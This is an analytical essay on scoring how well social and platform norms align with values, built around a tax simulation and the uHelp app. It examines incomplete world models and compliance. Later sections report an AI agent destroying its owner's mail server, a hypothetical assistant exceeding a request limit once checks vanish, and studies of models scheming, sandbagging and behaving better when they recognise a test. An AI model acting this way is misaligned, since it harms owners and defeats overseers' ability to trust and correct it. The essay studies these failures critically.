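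Skalse and Abate prove a related general result about maximising one reward on condition that another reaches a threshold. Apart from degenerate cases, no single reward function ranks all policies by that objective, because any single reward that captures a combination of objectives must amount to a weighted sum of them. They add that a single reward can still make one chosen policy the best. A designer might therefore find a score whose top-ranked norms involve no lying. But searches often stop at norms that are good enough rather than the best, and the score may rank those wrongly.

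Some rights concern what people are able to do, whether or not they ever do it. Members of uHelp, for example, might have a right to leave the app at any time. If nobody tries to leave, the paths can look the same with or without that right. Skalse and Abate discuss a similar instruction, that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. In a known environment, one can list the states from which return is possible and reward the agent accordingly, but no single reward function works in every environment. Since norms change which transitions are possible, the designer might need a new grading for each set of norms she compares.

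Osman and d'Inverno's general formula doesn't specify how to aggregate, so a designer could let a broken prohibition override everything else. She could also keep the prohibition out of the score and instead restrict which norms the search covers. Montes and Sierra already do this for practical reasons, by capping the chance of catching an evader at 50%. A 50% cap on each wealth group's tax rate would rule out three of their four optimised codes, however well they scored. Restricting the search seems to me the best way to handle a prohibition on the norms themselves, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will respect a prohibition on their own actions.

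### What the repairs need to know

Other summaries of the same paths would show a rare disaster more clearly. A tail-risk score averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. A worst-case score is the value of the single worst outcome. The table applies these scores to norms A and B.

| Summary | Norm A | Norm B | What the designer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by probability | 0.798 | 0.79 | How likely each path is, and how bad a collapse is compared with ordinary losses |
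| Average of the worst 1% | 0.62 | 0.79 | How likely the rare paths are, and how much of the tail to count |
| Worst case | −1 | 0.79 | Which paths are possible at all |

Path probabilities depend on what the agents choose to do, so the designer needs a model of their behaviour as well as of the norms. Tail-risk scores rely most on the probabilities that are hardest to estimate. With 500 simulated paths, a score based on the worst 1% uses only five of them. Scoring by the worst case requires no probabilities, but it gives the same score to a collapse that happens once in a thousand years and one that happens every other year. If every set of norms allows some small chance of collapse, they all score −1.

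When there are several values, the result can also depend on whether the designer first averages over paths or takes the minimum across values, as Montes and Sierra point out. Suppose half the paths end with grades of 1 for equality and −1 for fairness, and the other half end with the reverse. Both values average 0, so the lower average is 0. But every path ends terribly for one of the values, and the average of each path's lower grade is −1. A designer who wants every outcome to be tolerable should take the minimum within each path before averaging.

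Scoring every visited state, an alternative that Montes and Sierra mention, takes the middle of a path into account. In the two prisoner's dilemma games, the average grade would be −0.51 for five rounds each and −0.14 for taking turns. This method would also rank the cars sensibly. With grades of 0 for safe, −0.2 for unsafe and −0.6 for an accident, the car that recovers from a crash averages about −0.27, below the 0 of the car that stayed safe.

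The designer then has to decide how to combine the grades along a path. An average counts one round at −0.8 the same as eight rounds at −0.1, while a minimum doesn't reflect how long the worst moment lasted. The average may be acceptable for inequality between two players. But many hospital patients would accept eight mildly uncomfortable hours to avoid one hour of agony, and the designer would have to ask them how many more hours they would accept.

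## A closed list of states and an open world

Grades and preferences apply to states, so anything the states leave out cannot affect an alignment score. If a designer has not thought of recording pain, for example, she cannot ask patients how they would trade hours of discomfort against an hour of agony.

Montes and Sierra's method begins by defining the variables that "completely specify" the state of the system. Sierra and colleagues add that the state changes only through admissible events and actions that comply with the regulations. Together, these assumptions describe a closed world, where situations can differ only in the listed variables and nothing can happen that the rules don't provide for.

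According to *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), one route to alignment is to give a system values and priority rules broad enough to guide it in any situation it encounters. The alternative is to build machines that are moral agents themselves, which the paper describes as unrealistic. An alignment score covers only the situations in the model, so its usefulness depends on how closely those situations match the ones the system will face.

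### How a list of states can be incomplete

A closed model can fail in at least four ways:

- A variable is missing. In the tax simulation, an agent's state consists of its wealth and its wealth group. A nurse who works sixty hours a week and an heir who has never worked are identical if each has 40.
- A state is missing, although the variables are there. Wealth in the simulation cannot fall below zero, so nobody can be in debt. An evader whose fine exceeds her wealth hands over everything and owes nothing.
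- An action is missing. The simulated agents cannot emigrate, work less or give their money to a relative before the tax is due.
- The concepts no longer fit. uHelp counts requests for help. If members let software assistants send requests for them, five requests may represent one parent looking for one babysitter. The count is accurate, but it no longer measures how much help people ask for.

The three states in Barez and Torr's self-driving car example describe only the car itself, so they leave out what happens to other drivers. On a motorway, a very slow car can make the drivers behind it brake hard or overtake dangerously. If two of those drivers collide, the slow car is still in the state "safe", and "always drive slow" keeps its score of 0.

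### Adding work to the tax simulation

The common fund in the tax simulation grows by 5% in every round regardless of the tax rates, and this growth is the only source of new wealth. Total wealth therefore grows faster when the authorities collect more tax. Ignoring evasion, they collect about 29% of all wealth in the first round under the equality norms, which makes the society 1.5% richer, and 60% under the combined norms, which makes it 3% richer. Confiscating everything in every round would increase total wealth by 63% over ten rounds.

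Three of the four optimised codes take more than 70% of some group's wealth in every round. The fairness norms take 72% from the second-richest group, the balanced norms take 74% from the middle group, and the combined norms take 79% from the second-poorest. This last group gets 28% of the fund back, so by the same rough calculation its average wealth still rises from 30 to about 51 in the first round. But what a member gets back hardly depends on what she pays in. If she had saved one more unit, she would lose 0.79 of it to the tax and get less than 0.01 back from the fund. Many real people in her position would stop saving, work less or leave. The simulated agents can't do any of these things, so these responses can't lower the score.

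The model is a toy, so it would be unfair to criticise these rates as if they were a proposal. It can still show how much an omission affects the ranking of norms.

Suppose the designer adds one variable, whether an agent works, and grades each state for work as twice the share of agents who work, minus 1. Suppose also that everyone in a wealth group stops working if the group's tax rate exceeds some limit. The table shows the average of the grades for equality, fairness and work under three possible limits, with the published scores for equality and fairness held fixed.

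| | Equality and fairness only | People stop above 50% | People stop above 62% | People stop above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality norms | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Fairness norms | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Combined norms | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Balanced norms | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Without the new variable, the combined norms have the highest average. If people stop working when taxed above 50%, the combined norms come last, because four of the five groups pay more than that under them, and the fairness norms come first. With a limit of 62%, the balanced norms come first, and with a limit of 70%, the combined norms do again. The best set of norms therefore depends on how people respond to taxes, which the original model leaves out.

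This calculation is crude because real people respond gradually, and those who stopped working would become poorer, which would change the other two scores. But an omitted variable can cause trouble even without a value of its own. Suppose the richest fifth of the agents leave at the start and take their money with them. The remaining agents' wealth is spread evenly from 0 to 80 instead of 0 to 100, so the Gini index and the equality score stay the same, although the society has lost 36% of its wealth.

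Emigration could even improve the fairness score. If five evaders are in the poorest group and five are rich, the score is 0. If the five rich evaders then leave the country, only poor evaders remain and the score rises to its maximum of 1, although half of the evaders have escaped punishment.

The earlier theorem concerned attributes omitted from the objective. Work is missing from the simulation as well as the objective, which weakens the defence that designers can look at the results before they adopt any norms. Because the program tracks wealth, Montes and Sierra could see on a plot that evaders had become rich, but they could not have seen from any plot whether people had stopped working.

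### Small worlds and growing awareness

Every model of a decision leaves something out. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a founding work of decision theory, Leonard Savage called the complete description of everything relevant the "grand world" and the simplified version people use a "small world". In his best-known example, someone making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Two states, "good" and "rotten", are enough for this choice.

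The omelette's small world leaves out tomorrow's weather, which is harmless because the weather doesn't depend on what happens to the egg or change which choice is best. Work can't be left out as safely, because it depends on the tax rates the designer is choosing. Savage thought it unlikely that a seemingly sound small world would seriously mislead anyone, but admitted he had no practical test for telling when one would.

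His theory also takes the list of states as given. Bayes's rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, redistributes probability among states already on the list. A state with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. Economists use the term "unawareness" for not having thought of a possibility, which is different from thinking it unlikely.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, offer a theory of how the list grows. They build it from the acts that a person thinks she can choose and the consequences she thinks can follow. A state specifies one consequence for each act, so

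number of states = (number of consequences)^(number of acts)

Two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, the original four plus five new ones. Discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8, because each original state splits into two, according to which consequence the new act would lead to.

People can also discover a link between an act and a consequence they already knew about. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but they did not know that the bowls could help spread the fever. In Karni and Vierø's terms, a state that had seemed impossible turned out to be possible.

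They propose that when the list grows, the old states keep their relative probabilities:

π(s) / π(s′) = π*(s) / π*(s′)

Here π and π* are the probabilities before and after the discovery, and s and s′ are any two states that the person already considered possible. When the person discovers a new act, the rule applies to the groups of new states that s and s′ have split into. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. The main assumption is that a discovery doesn't change how people rank options that differ only in the old states.

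For an alignment score, this would work as follows. Suppose a norm leads to an outcome graded 0.8 with probability 0.9 and to one graded −0.2 with probability 0.1, so it scores 0.70. The designer then realises that members might abandon the platform, which she grades −1. If she gives this a probability of p, the other two outcomes keep their ratio of nine to one, and the score becomes

0.70 × (1 − p) − p = 0.70 − 1.7p

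A rival norm that scores 0.60 and carries no such risk is better if p is above about 6%. The theory doesn't specify what p should be. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where a person's initial probabilities come from either. This is a fair defence of their theory, but the designer still can't calculate her score without an estimate of p.

It is also doubtful that the ratios stay constant in this setting. If she learns that people leave when taxes are high, outcomes in which the rich stay and pay become less likely relative to the other outcomes she had already considered. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2018) extends the theory to discoveries that rule out some of the old states.

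### When the old concepts disappear

Sometimes a new model replaces the old list of states instead of adding to it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and the goal would then no longer refer to anything in the model, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

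De Blanc's solution is to translate each new state into the old ones. If f is the old grading function and φ turns a new state into a set of old states with probabilities, the grade of a new state s is the expected value of f over the old states in φ(s). He chooses φ so that each model can replace the other with as little change as possible to the predicted effects of actions and to what the agent is predicted to see.

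He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five. The program matches the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and treats the new middle location as about equally likely to be either of the two old middle locations. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been the second location from the left, standing in the new middle would have been worth about half as much as reaching the goal.

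de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that it takes too much computation for large models. He rejects the easier solution of defining the goal by the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. Programmers care about what the agent does to its environment, and the inputs are only a proxy for that.

A designer of norms can rewrite her grading function by hand, so the crisis is less severe for her. But if work were added as a variable to the tax simulation, translating new states into old ones would not be enough. The obvious translation drops work and keeps wealth and wealth group, so the fairness grade would be the same whether everyone works or nobody does. That preserves the old value, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give work.

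### Objectives as incomplete contracts

People who write contracts face much the same problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a machine's objective with a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that states what each party receives for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the parties' interests perfectly, but economists and legal scholars have long held that writing one is usually impossible.

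Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to pay $200 for the delivery of 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. This seemingly complete promise doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The parties may not have thought of the hurricane, or they may have decided that writing a clause about it would cost more than it was worth. They may also have left something out because no court could verify it. Designers of objectives leave things out for similar reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

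Contracts work anyway because law and custom fill many of their gaps. The parties did not intend the farmer to deliver peas after a hurricane, and a court can supply the missing term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could connect an incomplete objective to these institutions, as people do.

Human participants can also fill gaps in a platform's norms, so an incomplete model may make the norms look worse than they are. A uHelp volunteer who collects a child from school and finds that he has a fever will probably call his mother, although no norm requires it. A simulation that contains only the listed actions would leave out this call. A software agent that arranges the same trip might only record it as complete.

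People may also leave a gap deliberately when they expect to learn more later and would rather renegotiate or let a third party decide. A new platform could set its rules on payments in advance and leave disputes between members to a mediator. This is often sensible, but the designer can't score that part of the system without predicting what the mediator will decide.

### Side effects and what penalties for them assume

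AI safety researchers use the term "negative side effect" for harm to something that the objective leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare it to the failure to think of every contingency when writing a contract.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a case in which an AI agent tried to protect a secret for someone who was not its owner. It could have asked that person to change a password, but it destroyed its own mail server instead, apparently without accounting for the fact that its owner would also lose the use of the server. The paper compares this to the frame problem in early AI, where programmers needed a very large number of rules to state what each action changes and what it leaves alone.

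One proposed remedy is to penalise an agent for changing the world more than it needs to. Applied to norms, the score would become

Penalised score = Algn(N, v) − λ × E[ d(out(P), b) ]

where b is a baseline state, d measures how far the final state is from it, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The attraction is that the designer doesn't have to list every possible harm, because any large change lowers the score.

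But d can compare states only by the variables they contain. If everyone in the tax simulation stopped working and kept the same wealth, the distance would be zero. The penalty also counts the changes that the norms are supposed to make. By the rough calculation used earlier, the equality norms move a group's average wealth by about 8 in the first round, and the fairness norms move it by about 26. Without norms it doesn't move, so with a large enough λ the best policy is to do nothing about inequality. The designer also has to choose a baseline. If it is the starting state, the penalty includes changes that would have happened without the norms. If it is the state the society would have reached without the norms, the designer has to predict that state with the same incomplete model.

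Later proposals measure impact less directly. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues penalised an agent for making other states unreachable. Alexander Turner and colleagues penalised changes in an agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, and found that even randomly generated goals worked in small test worlds. This is an improvement because an agent that destroys its mail server becomes worse at many tasks, whether or not anyone listed "email works" as something to protect. But if the agent's model doesn't connect the server with those tasks, the penalty will be zero.

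### Proofs about a model of the world

The completeness of a model matters even more to people who want proof that a system is safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe a programme with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If the world model omits a way the system could cause harm, the system can be dangerous even when the proof is valid.

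In the same year, Andrew Dickson objected that a proof is about symbols, not the world itself. He argued that the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model in enough detail for a strong guarantee.

Supporters can answer that the model can allow for a wide range of results rather than predict exactly what will happen. The proof then has to hold for all of them. Engineers can also monitor the system and hand control to a simpler backup when observations fall outside the range. The 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that generates theories to explain its data and tracks its uncertainty about them. Unlike a model with a fixed list of states, such a system could add possibilities that its designers had not considered.

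These answers are most convincing for well-understood machinery, such as part of a power grid, where engineers can state a range wide enough to cover nearly everything that might happen but narrow enough to be useful. Such a range is much harder to find when the model includes people. For example, a model of taxpayers that allowed for every possible reaction to a 79% tax would rule out almost nothing.

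### Larger samples, closed platforms and revised norms

Sierra and colleagues suggest random sampling to handle very large worlds. Running more paths makes a designer less likely to miss a rare event, but only if the event can happen in the simulation. If the program gives agents no way to emigrate, emigration won't appear in five million paths any more than it did in 500. The tax simulation already has infinitely many states, but an infinite list can still be incomplete, just as the list of even numbers doesn't include 3.

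Barez and Torr suggest extending their model to cases where the system can't fully observe the state it is in. This would help a car that can't tell whether the road is icy, but only if the designer has included icy roads in the list of states.

A much better reply is that some worlds are closed. Sierra and colleagues took their postulates from *A manifesto for conscientious design of hybrid online social systems*, by Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues. It defines a class of systems with a boundary between inside and outside, where only actions that pass through the system's own technology have any effect inside the system. A later article by the same four researchers, *Ethical Online AI Systems through Conscientious Design*, describes the result as an online institution. A chess server, for example, can reject every illegal move, so nothing outside its rules can change the position on the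 board. If a value concerns only what the platform records, such as whether it counts every vote equally, the designer can list all the relevant states.

Many values also concern what happens outside the institution. Noriega and colleagues distinguish the institution's rules, the technology that implements them and the world in which people use it. Facts in the world enter the institution through a "counts-as" relation. For example, showing an identity card counts as proving who you are. One of the values they list for uHelp is that nobody without proper credentials should pick up a child. The app can refuse to give the job to an unverified member, but if a verified volunteer sends his brother instead, the app may still record a safe pick-up.

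The manifesto includes a case of harm outside a platform's boundary. Researchers collected the data of 70,000 users of the dating site OKCupid and published it online, which harmed those users' privacy without requiring any change to the site's own records. Noriega and colleagues worry that by the time people understand such side effects, it may be too late to control them. They also define these systems as open, meaning that agents can join and leave at any time. The tax simulation, with its fixed population of 200, is therefore more closed than the systems its method is meant for.

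Designers have some choice about where to put the boundary. Noriega and colleagues imagine a TV game show in which participants can form coalitions and cast a collective vote. The designer could provide a button for the vote and ignore how the coalition reached its decision, or move the negotiations onto the platform and regulate them. Moving them would bring more of what matters into the model, unless participants negotiated by phone instead.

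Norms can also change while a system is running. Montes and Sierra cite 2013 work by Morales and colleagues on automating this, and in the uHelp design, members agree on new norms that the software translates into code and enforces. Revision works well for problems that someone notices and that the existing variables can express. But suppose volunteers are becoming exhausted and the app records only requests and offers. Members could lower the limit on requests, but the limit could not depend on how tired the volunteers are. That would require a new variable, which the postulate of a fixed ontology rules out. If an engineer added one anyway, she would have to revise the grading functions that depend on it, and the new scores might not be comparable with the old.

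Volunteers can complain of exhaustion even if the app has no field for it. An operator could therefore collect complaints in people's own words and look for any that her variables don't cover. She could then add a rough version of the missing variable, as with work in the tax simulation, and check whether the same norms still score highest.

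## Norms on paper and the behaviour of agents

A model can list every relevant state and action and still give norms the wrong score, because it may be wrong about what the agents will do. Sierra and colleagues want to know how well a whole system fits a value, but their formula scores norms. They get from one to the other by assuming that norms govern behaviour. Written out, the argument is:

1. The norms have a high degree of alignment with the value.
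2. The agents behave the way the model of those norms says they will.
3. Therefore the system behaves in line with the value.

The second step is a claim about the agents, which a high score for the norms does not support. Sierra and colleagues come closest to stating it in their postulate that the world changes only through admissible events and actions that "comply with the regulations". In such a system, a forbidden action has no effect, so nobody can break a norm.

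Agents can also follow every rule and still surprise the designer. In the taxed prisoner's dilemma, the tax comes off each gain automatically, so the players can't evade it, but they still choose whether to cooperate. Without tax, each player gains more if both cooperate than if both defect, but the incremental tax leaves each with 3 either way. Two players who had learned to cooperate because they gained more that way would lose their reason to do so. This loss of incentive can't affect the published scores, because the simulated players either repeat one move or choose at random, whatever the tax.

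### Regimentation, sanctions and detection

Montes and Sierra chose to regulate agents from outside because the host of an open platform rarely has access to the agents' inner workings. Without that access, the host also can't look inside an agent to find out whether it will comply with the norms.

Under regimentation, the platform blocks the forbidden action, so nobody has to look for violations. Where that isn't possible, the host has to detect violations and impose sanctions. Montes and Sierra describe regimentation as the extreme case of such enforcement, in which the chance of detection is 1. That description works for a tax, because the authorities can collect the unpaid amount from everyone they catch, but not for acts that nobody can undo. A uHelp volunteer who publishes a family's address has broken the norm even if the moderators always notice, and she may think it was worth the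 penalty.

*Programming norm-aware agents* describes software agents that deliberately choose whether to obey a norm. They may violate it and accept the sanction if, for example, obeying would keep them from achieving an important goal. According to *Engineering norm aware BDI agents*, an earlier method gave agents a new goal for every obligation and suppressed any plan that violated a prohibition, so they could never decide to break a norm. A host could rely on this if she had programmed all the agents herself, but then she wouldn't need to regulate them from outside.

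A self-interested agent breaks a norm when it expects to gain more from violation than from compliance. Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, in *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, give such an agent two versions of the world to plan with, one in which it goes unpunished and one in which it suffers the sanction. If P is the probability of detection, a forbidden action leads to the second version with probability P and to the first with probability 1 − P. In simplified form, the agent breaks the norm if

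(1 − P) × (value of going unpunished) + P × (value of being punished) > value of complying

If these three values are 10, 0 and 6, the agent breaks the norm whenever P is below 0.4. The sanction can be a fine, or it can take away some of the agent's actions, as when a platform suspends a member.

Raising P usually costs money. In *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi simulated selfish agents travelling along lanes, with norms that set each lane's direction. They varied the chance of detecting a violation from 1% to 13%. With ten agents, the fines covered the cost of enforcement up to a detection rate of about 9%, and profit was highest at 3%. They warn that such a low rate may cause so many coordination problems that the norms become useless. An authority funded by its fines would therefore have a financial reason to tolerate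 violations.

Catching evaders costs nothing in the tax simulation, so the search could raise the chance of detection without penalty. Three of the four optimised codes set it at 44% or 45%, close to the cap of 50%.

### How the score depends on compliance

Montes and Sierra say that the framework covers agents ranging from the blindly obedient to those with complex decision-making, and that the norms and the agents' decisions together determine what happens. The score therefore describes a set of norms in a particular population. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on who is in the society. They compare this to the results of *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2016), which simulated norm-compliant and self-interested agents under different penalties and chances of detection.

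The effect can be large. Suppose uHelp is choosing between two norms for busy evenings. Norm A puts urgent requests first and requires members to be honest about what is urgent. It scores 0.6 for fairness if members obey it and −0.4 if they break it, because the least scrupulous members then get help first. Norm B serves requests in the order they arrive. It scores 0.4 if members obey it and 0.3 if they break it, since jumping this queue gains them little. If members comply with probability c, the expected scores are

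Score of A = 0.6c − 0.4(1 − c) = c − 0.4

Score of B = 0.4c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.3 + 0.1c

The two are equal when 0.9c = 0.7, or c ≈ 0.78.

| Compliance | Norm A | Norm B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 78% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.36 |

A designer who assumes everyone will comply chooses norm A by a wide margin. If compliance is below about 78%, norm B is better.

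Members may obey the two norms at different rates, and norm A is more tempting to break. Since B always scores between 0.3 and 0.4, A will score higher than B if more than 80% of members comply with A, and lower if fewer than 70% do. Between those figures, which norm scores higher depends on how many members comply with B.

The calculation also assumes that each violation does the same amount of harm. If half the members called every request urgent, volunteers would learn very little from the word, and honest members would suffer too. Norm A might then become the worse choice well before compliance fell to 78%.

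### Taxpayers who do the arithmetic

Montes and Sierra's simulation includes tax evaders, but both the evaders and the honest taxpayers behave in a fixed way, whatever the rates. Montes and Sierra did this to keep the example simple, and say it isn't a feature of their method.

Suppose instead that every agent wanted to pay as little as possible on average in each round. An evader who is caught can lose at most all her wealth, so her expected payment, as a share of her wealth, is at most the chance of being caught. If the tax rate is higher than that chance, evasion is cheaper than paying the tax, however large the fine is.

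| Norms | Chance of catching an evader | Groups taxed at a higher rate | Agents in those groups | Published fairness score | Highest possible fairness score if they all evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness norms | 45% | 2 | 80 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Combined norms | 31% | 4 | 160 | 0.88 | −0.5 |
| Balanced norms | 45% | 3 | 120 | 0.74 | −0.33 |

The last column follows from the size of the poorest group. That group holds only 40 agents, so if 160 agents evade tax, at most a quarter of them can be in it, and the grade is at most 2 × 0.25 − 1 = −0.5. Montes and Sierra note that their fairness function would need changing if evaders outnumbered a wealth group, but they don't consider that their tax rates might produce that many evaders.

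The equality norms have no tax rate above their 44% chance of detection, so whether evasion pays depends on the size of the fine. If the fine is a share of the evader's wealth, paying the tax costs less than evading it in every group. The group with the highest rate pays 35%, while evading would cost its members 0.44 × (0.35 + 0.61), or about 42%, on average. The equality norms scored worst for fairness, but they would then be the only ones of the four that gave every taxpayer a financial reason to obey.

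Many real people pay their taxes because they are honest or dislike taking risks, so these figures show who would be tempted to evade but don't predict how many would. A designer could still rerun the search with agents who compare the two payments instead of following the fixed script. The new search would probably choose lower rates, since codes that lead to mass evasion would no longer score well.

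### Norms that agents have a reason to keep

Another approach is to look for norms that don't need enforcement. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) borrows an idea from evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population. A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, no agent can do better by switching to another norm.

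They tested this on simulated cars at a junction. In each encounter, a car scores 0 if it collides, 0.7 if it stops safely and 1 if it moves on safely. The program detects the situations in which cars collide, assigns different norms for them, and spreads the more successful norms. In encounters where one of two cars has to stop, the cars settled on giving way to the right in 49% of 1,000 simulations and to the left in the other 51%.

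Either norm is stable because a driver does worse by breaking it. If everyone gives way to the right, a car on the left that drives on gets 0 instead of 0.7, and a car on the right that stops gets 0.7 instead of 1. Morales and colleagues also introduced random competing norms over 400 rounds, and the original norms prevailed in all 100 simulations.

Norms that solve a coordination problem, such as which side of the road to drive on, easily become stable. Norms that require some people to give something up for others, such as paying taxes, are much harder to make stable because an evader gains at other people's expense.

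Stable norms can also be bad. When Morales and colleagues changed the reward for stopping to 0, the same as for a collision, the cars adopted norms of never giving way and avoided no collisions. When the researchers raised it to 1, the same as for moving, every car always gave way and traffic stood still indefinitely, an outcome that would get a perfect score for safety.

Morales and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't produce norms for a goal the agents don't share, and they plan to add sanctions. For example, a norm that made cars wait for pedestrians wouldn't spread if drivers cared only about their own speed and safety. The simulated cars can switch norms, but they always obey the one they have adopted, so they can't profess a norm and break it in secret. Stability is therefore a useful check on norms that already score well, but a poor way to choose which values a system should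 serve.

### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

The violators discussed so far break a norm because they benefit from it, and a host can respond by catching more of them or raising the penalty. An agent with an inner alignment problem may comply perfectly in every test because its learned goal happens to match the norm in those tests.

Suppose a company trains a software assistant to request help for busy parents on uHelp. A norm limits each family to five requests a week, and during training the app shows an error message whenever the assistant tries to send a sixth. The assistant could learn to respect the limit, or it could learn to avoid error messages. Both goals produce the same behaviour while the message appears. If an update removes the message and relies on members to follow the limit in good faith, an assistant with the second goal will start sending extra requests because the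 limit was never part of its goal, not because it has weighed the sanction against the gain.

Hubinger and colleagues named the problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They pointed out that training selects a model for its behaviour, so it may produce a model whose own objective differs from the one the trainers used. They worried most about a model that understands it is in training and behaves well so that its trainers won't change its objective. Their argument was theoretical, and they had no trained system to demonstrate it.

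Experiments on goal misgeneralisation later showed the simpler version of the problem, without deception. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes the agent that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. It also describes an agent trained to open chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys were plentiful, the agent kept collecting far more than it could use.

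In an experiment by Shah and colleagues (2022), an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it lost reward each time. The agent was small and its world was simple, but the experiment shows that an agent can be trained on a correct objective and behave well in training without learning the intended goal.

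A compliance rate from testing may therefore not hold after launch, which can affect the choice between norms A and B. Suppose agents obey norm A 98% of the time in tests, but 30% of real situations are unlike the tests, and agents obey it only 20% of the time in those situations. Overall compliance is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 75%. If the same rates apply to norm B, B is now the better choice, although the tests favoured A by a wide margin.

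Defenders of the framework can reply, with good reason, that a regimented norm works whatever an agent's goals are. If a chess server rejects illegal moves, a program can't make one, even if its training has left it with a very strange objective. A host who can block an action completely doesn't need to know why an agent might want to take it. This protection covers only actions that pass through the platform, and it doesn't determine which permitted actions the agent will choose.

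### Models trained on written rules

Unlike the agents in those experiments, today's language models can read a norm, so developers can train them on the text of the rules as well as on rewards for good behaviour.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI studied this method as a way to reduce scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. According to *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, the researchers developed 26 evaluations for covert actions such as lying, sabotage and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They then trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7%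 to 0.3% for o4-mini.

This is a large improvement, and if it reflects how the models behave in use, compliance is far above the 78% that norm A needs. But Apollo Research still found rare cases of serious misbehaviour. Models sometimes acted covertly, either without considering the rules or even after considering them. In very rare cases, a model made up new principles or badly misrepresented the existing ones.

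More seriously, the lower rates may not hold outside the tests. The models sometimes reasoned explicitly that they were being evaluated, and Apollo Research found that this awareness increased with training. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the researchers established a causal link between this awareness and less scheming. Part of the drop may therefore come from models recognising a test.

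The detection model above gives one reason why this matters. A self-interested agent obeys when it expects to be caught, and an agent that recognises a test has good reason to expect that. It would behave well in the test whether or not it cared about the rule. The study doesn't establish that o3 or o4-mini reasoned this way, but low rates in tests that a model can recognise are only weak evidence that it didn't.

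The researchers could read the models' reasoning, but the host of an open platform usually can't read the reasoning of other people's agents. She can still measure compliance after launch if she allows for the violations she misses. Suppose moderators record violations of norm A in 12% of cases but catch only 45% of violations. The true violation rate is then 0.12 / 0.45, or about 27%, so compliance is 73% rather than the apparent 88%. Norm A would be the better norm at 88%, but at 73% norm B is better if members would obey it equally often. She could estimate the detection rate by having a few test accounts break the norm and counting how many the moderators catch. Compliance would still look higher than it is if agents hide their violations better than the test accounts do.

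## Values that change after they have been written down

A uHelp operator can know exactly what her members value today and still be wrong about what they will value in three years, because evidence about their present values does not show how those values will change. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 articles and defined value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. They also warn that such agents may shape how human values develop.

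### Four kinds of change

People describe quite different things as a change in values. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel drew distinctions much like the ones below in *Design for value change* (2018), which Osman and d'Inverno cite.

| Kind of change | Example in uHelp | Osman and d'Inverno | The 2019 and 2022 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new context | A community that supports older people joins | Separate importances for each context | A separate function for each context |
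| A new understanding of the same value | Members start counting offers of help as well as help given | A new property under the old label | A new function under the old label |
| A new order of importance | An even division of work comes to matter as much as balanced give and take | New importances | New weights in the aggregation function |
| A value not held before | Members begin to care about privacy | A new taxonomy or branch, once an engineer writes a property for it | A new function, and perhaps new variables in the state |

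A designer can therefore represent all four kinds of change between one calculation and the next. Osman and d'Inverno make this easiest, and they say that taxonomies change rarely but do evolve. But each score uses one fixed version of the taxonomy.

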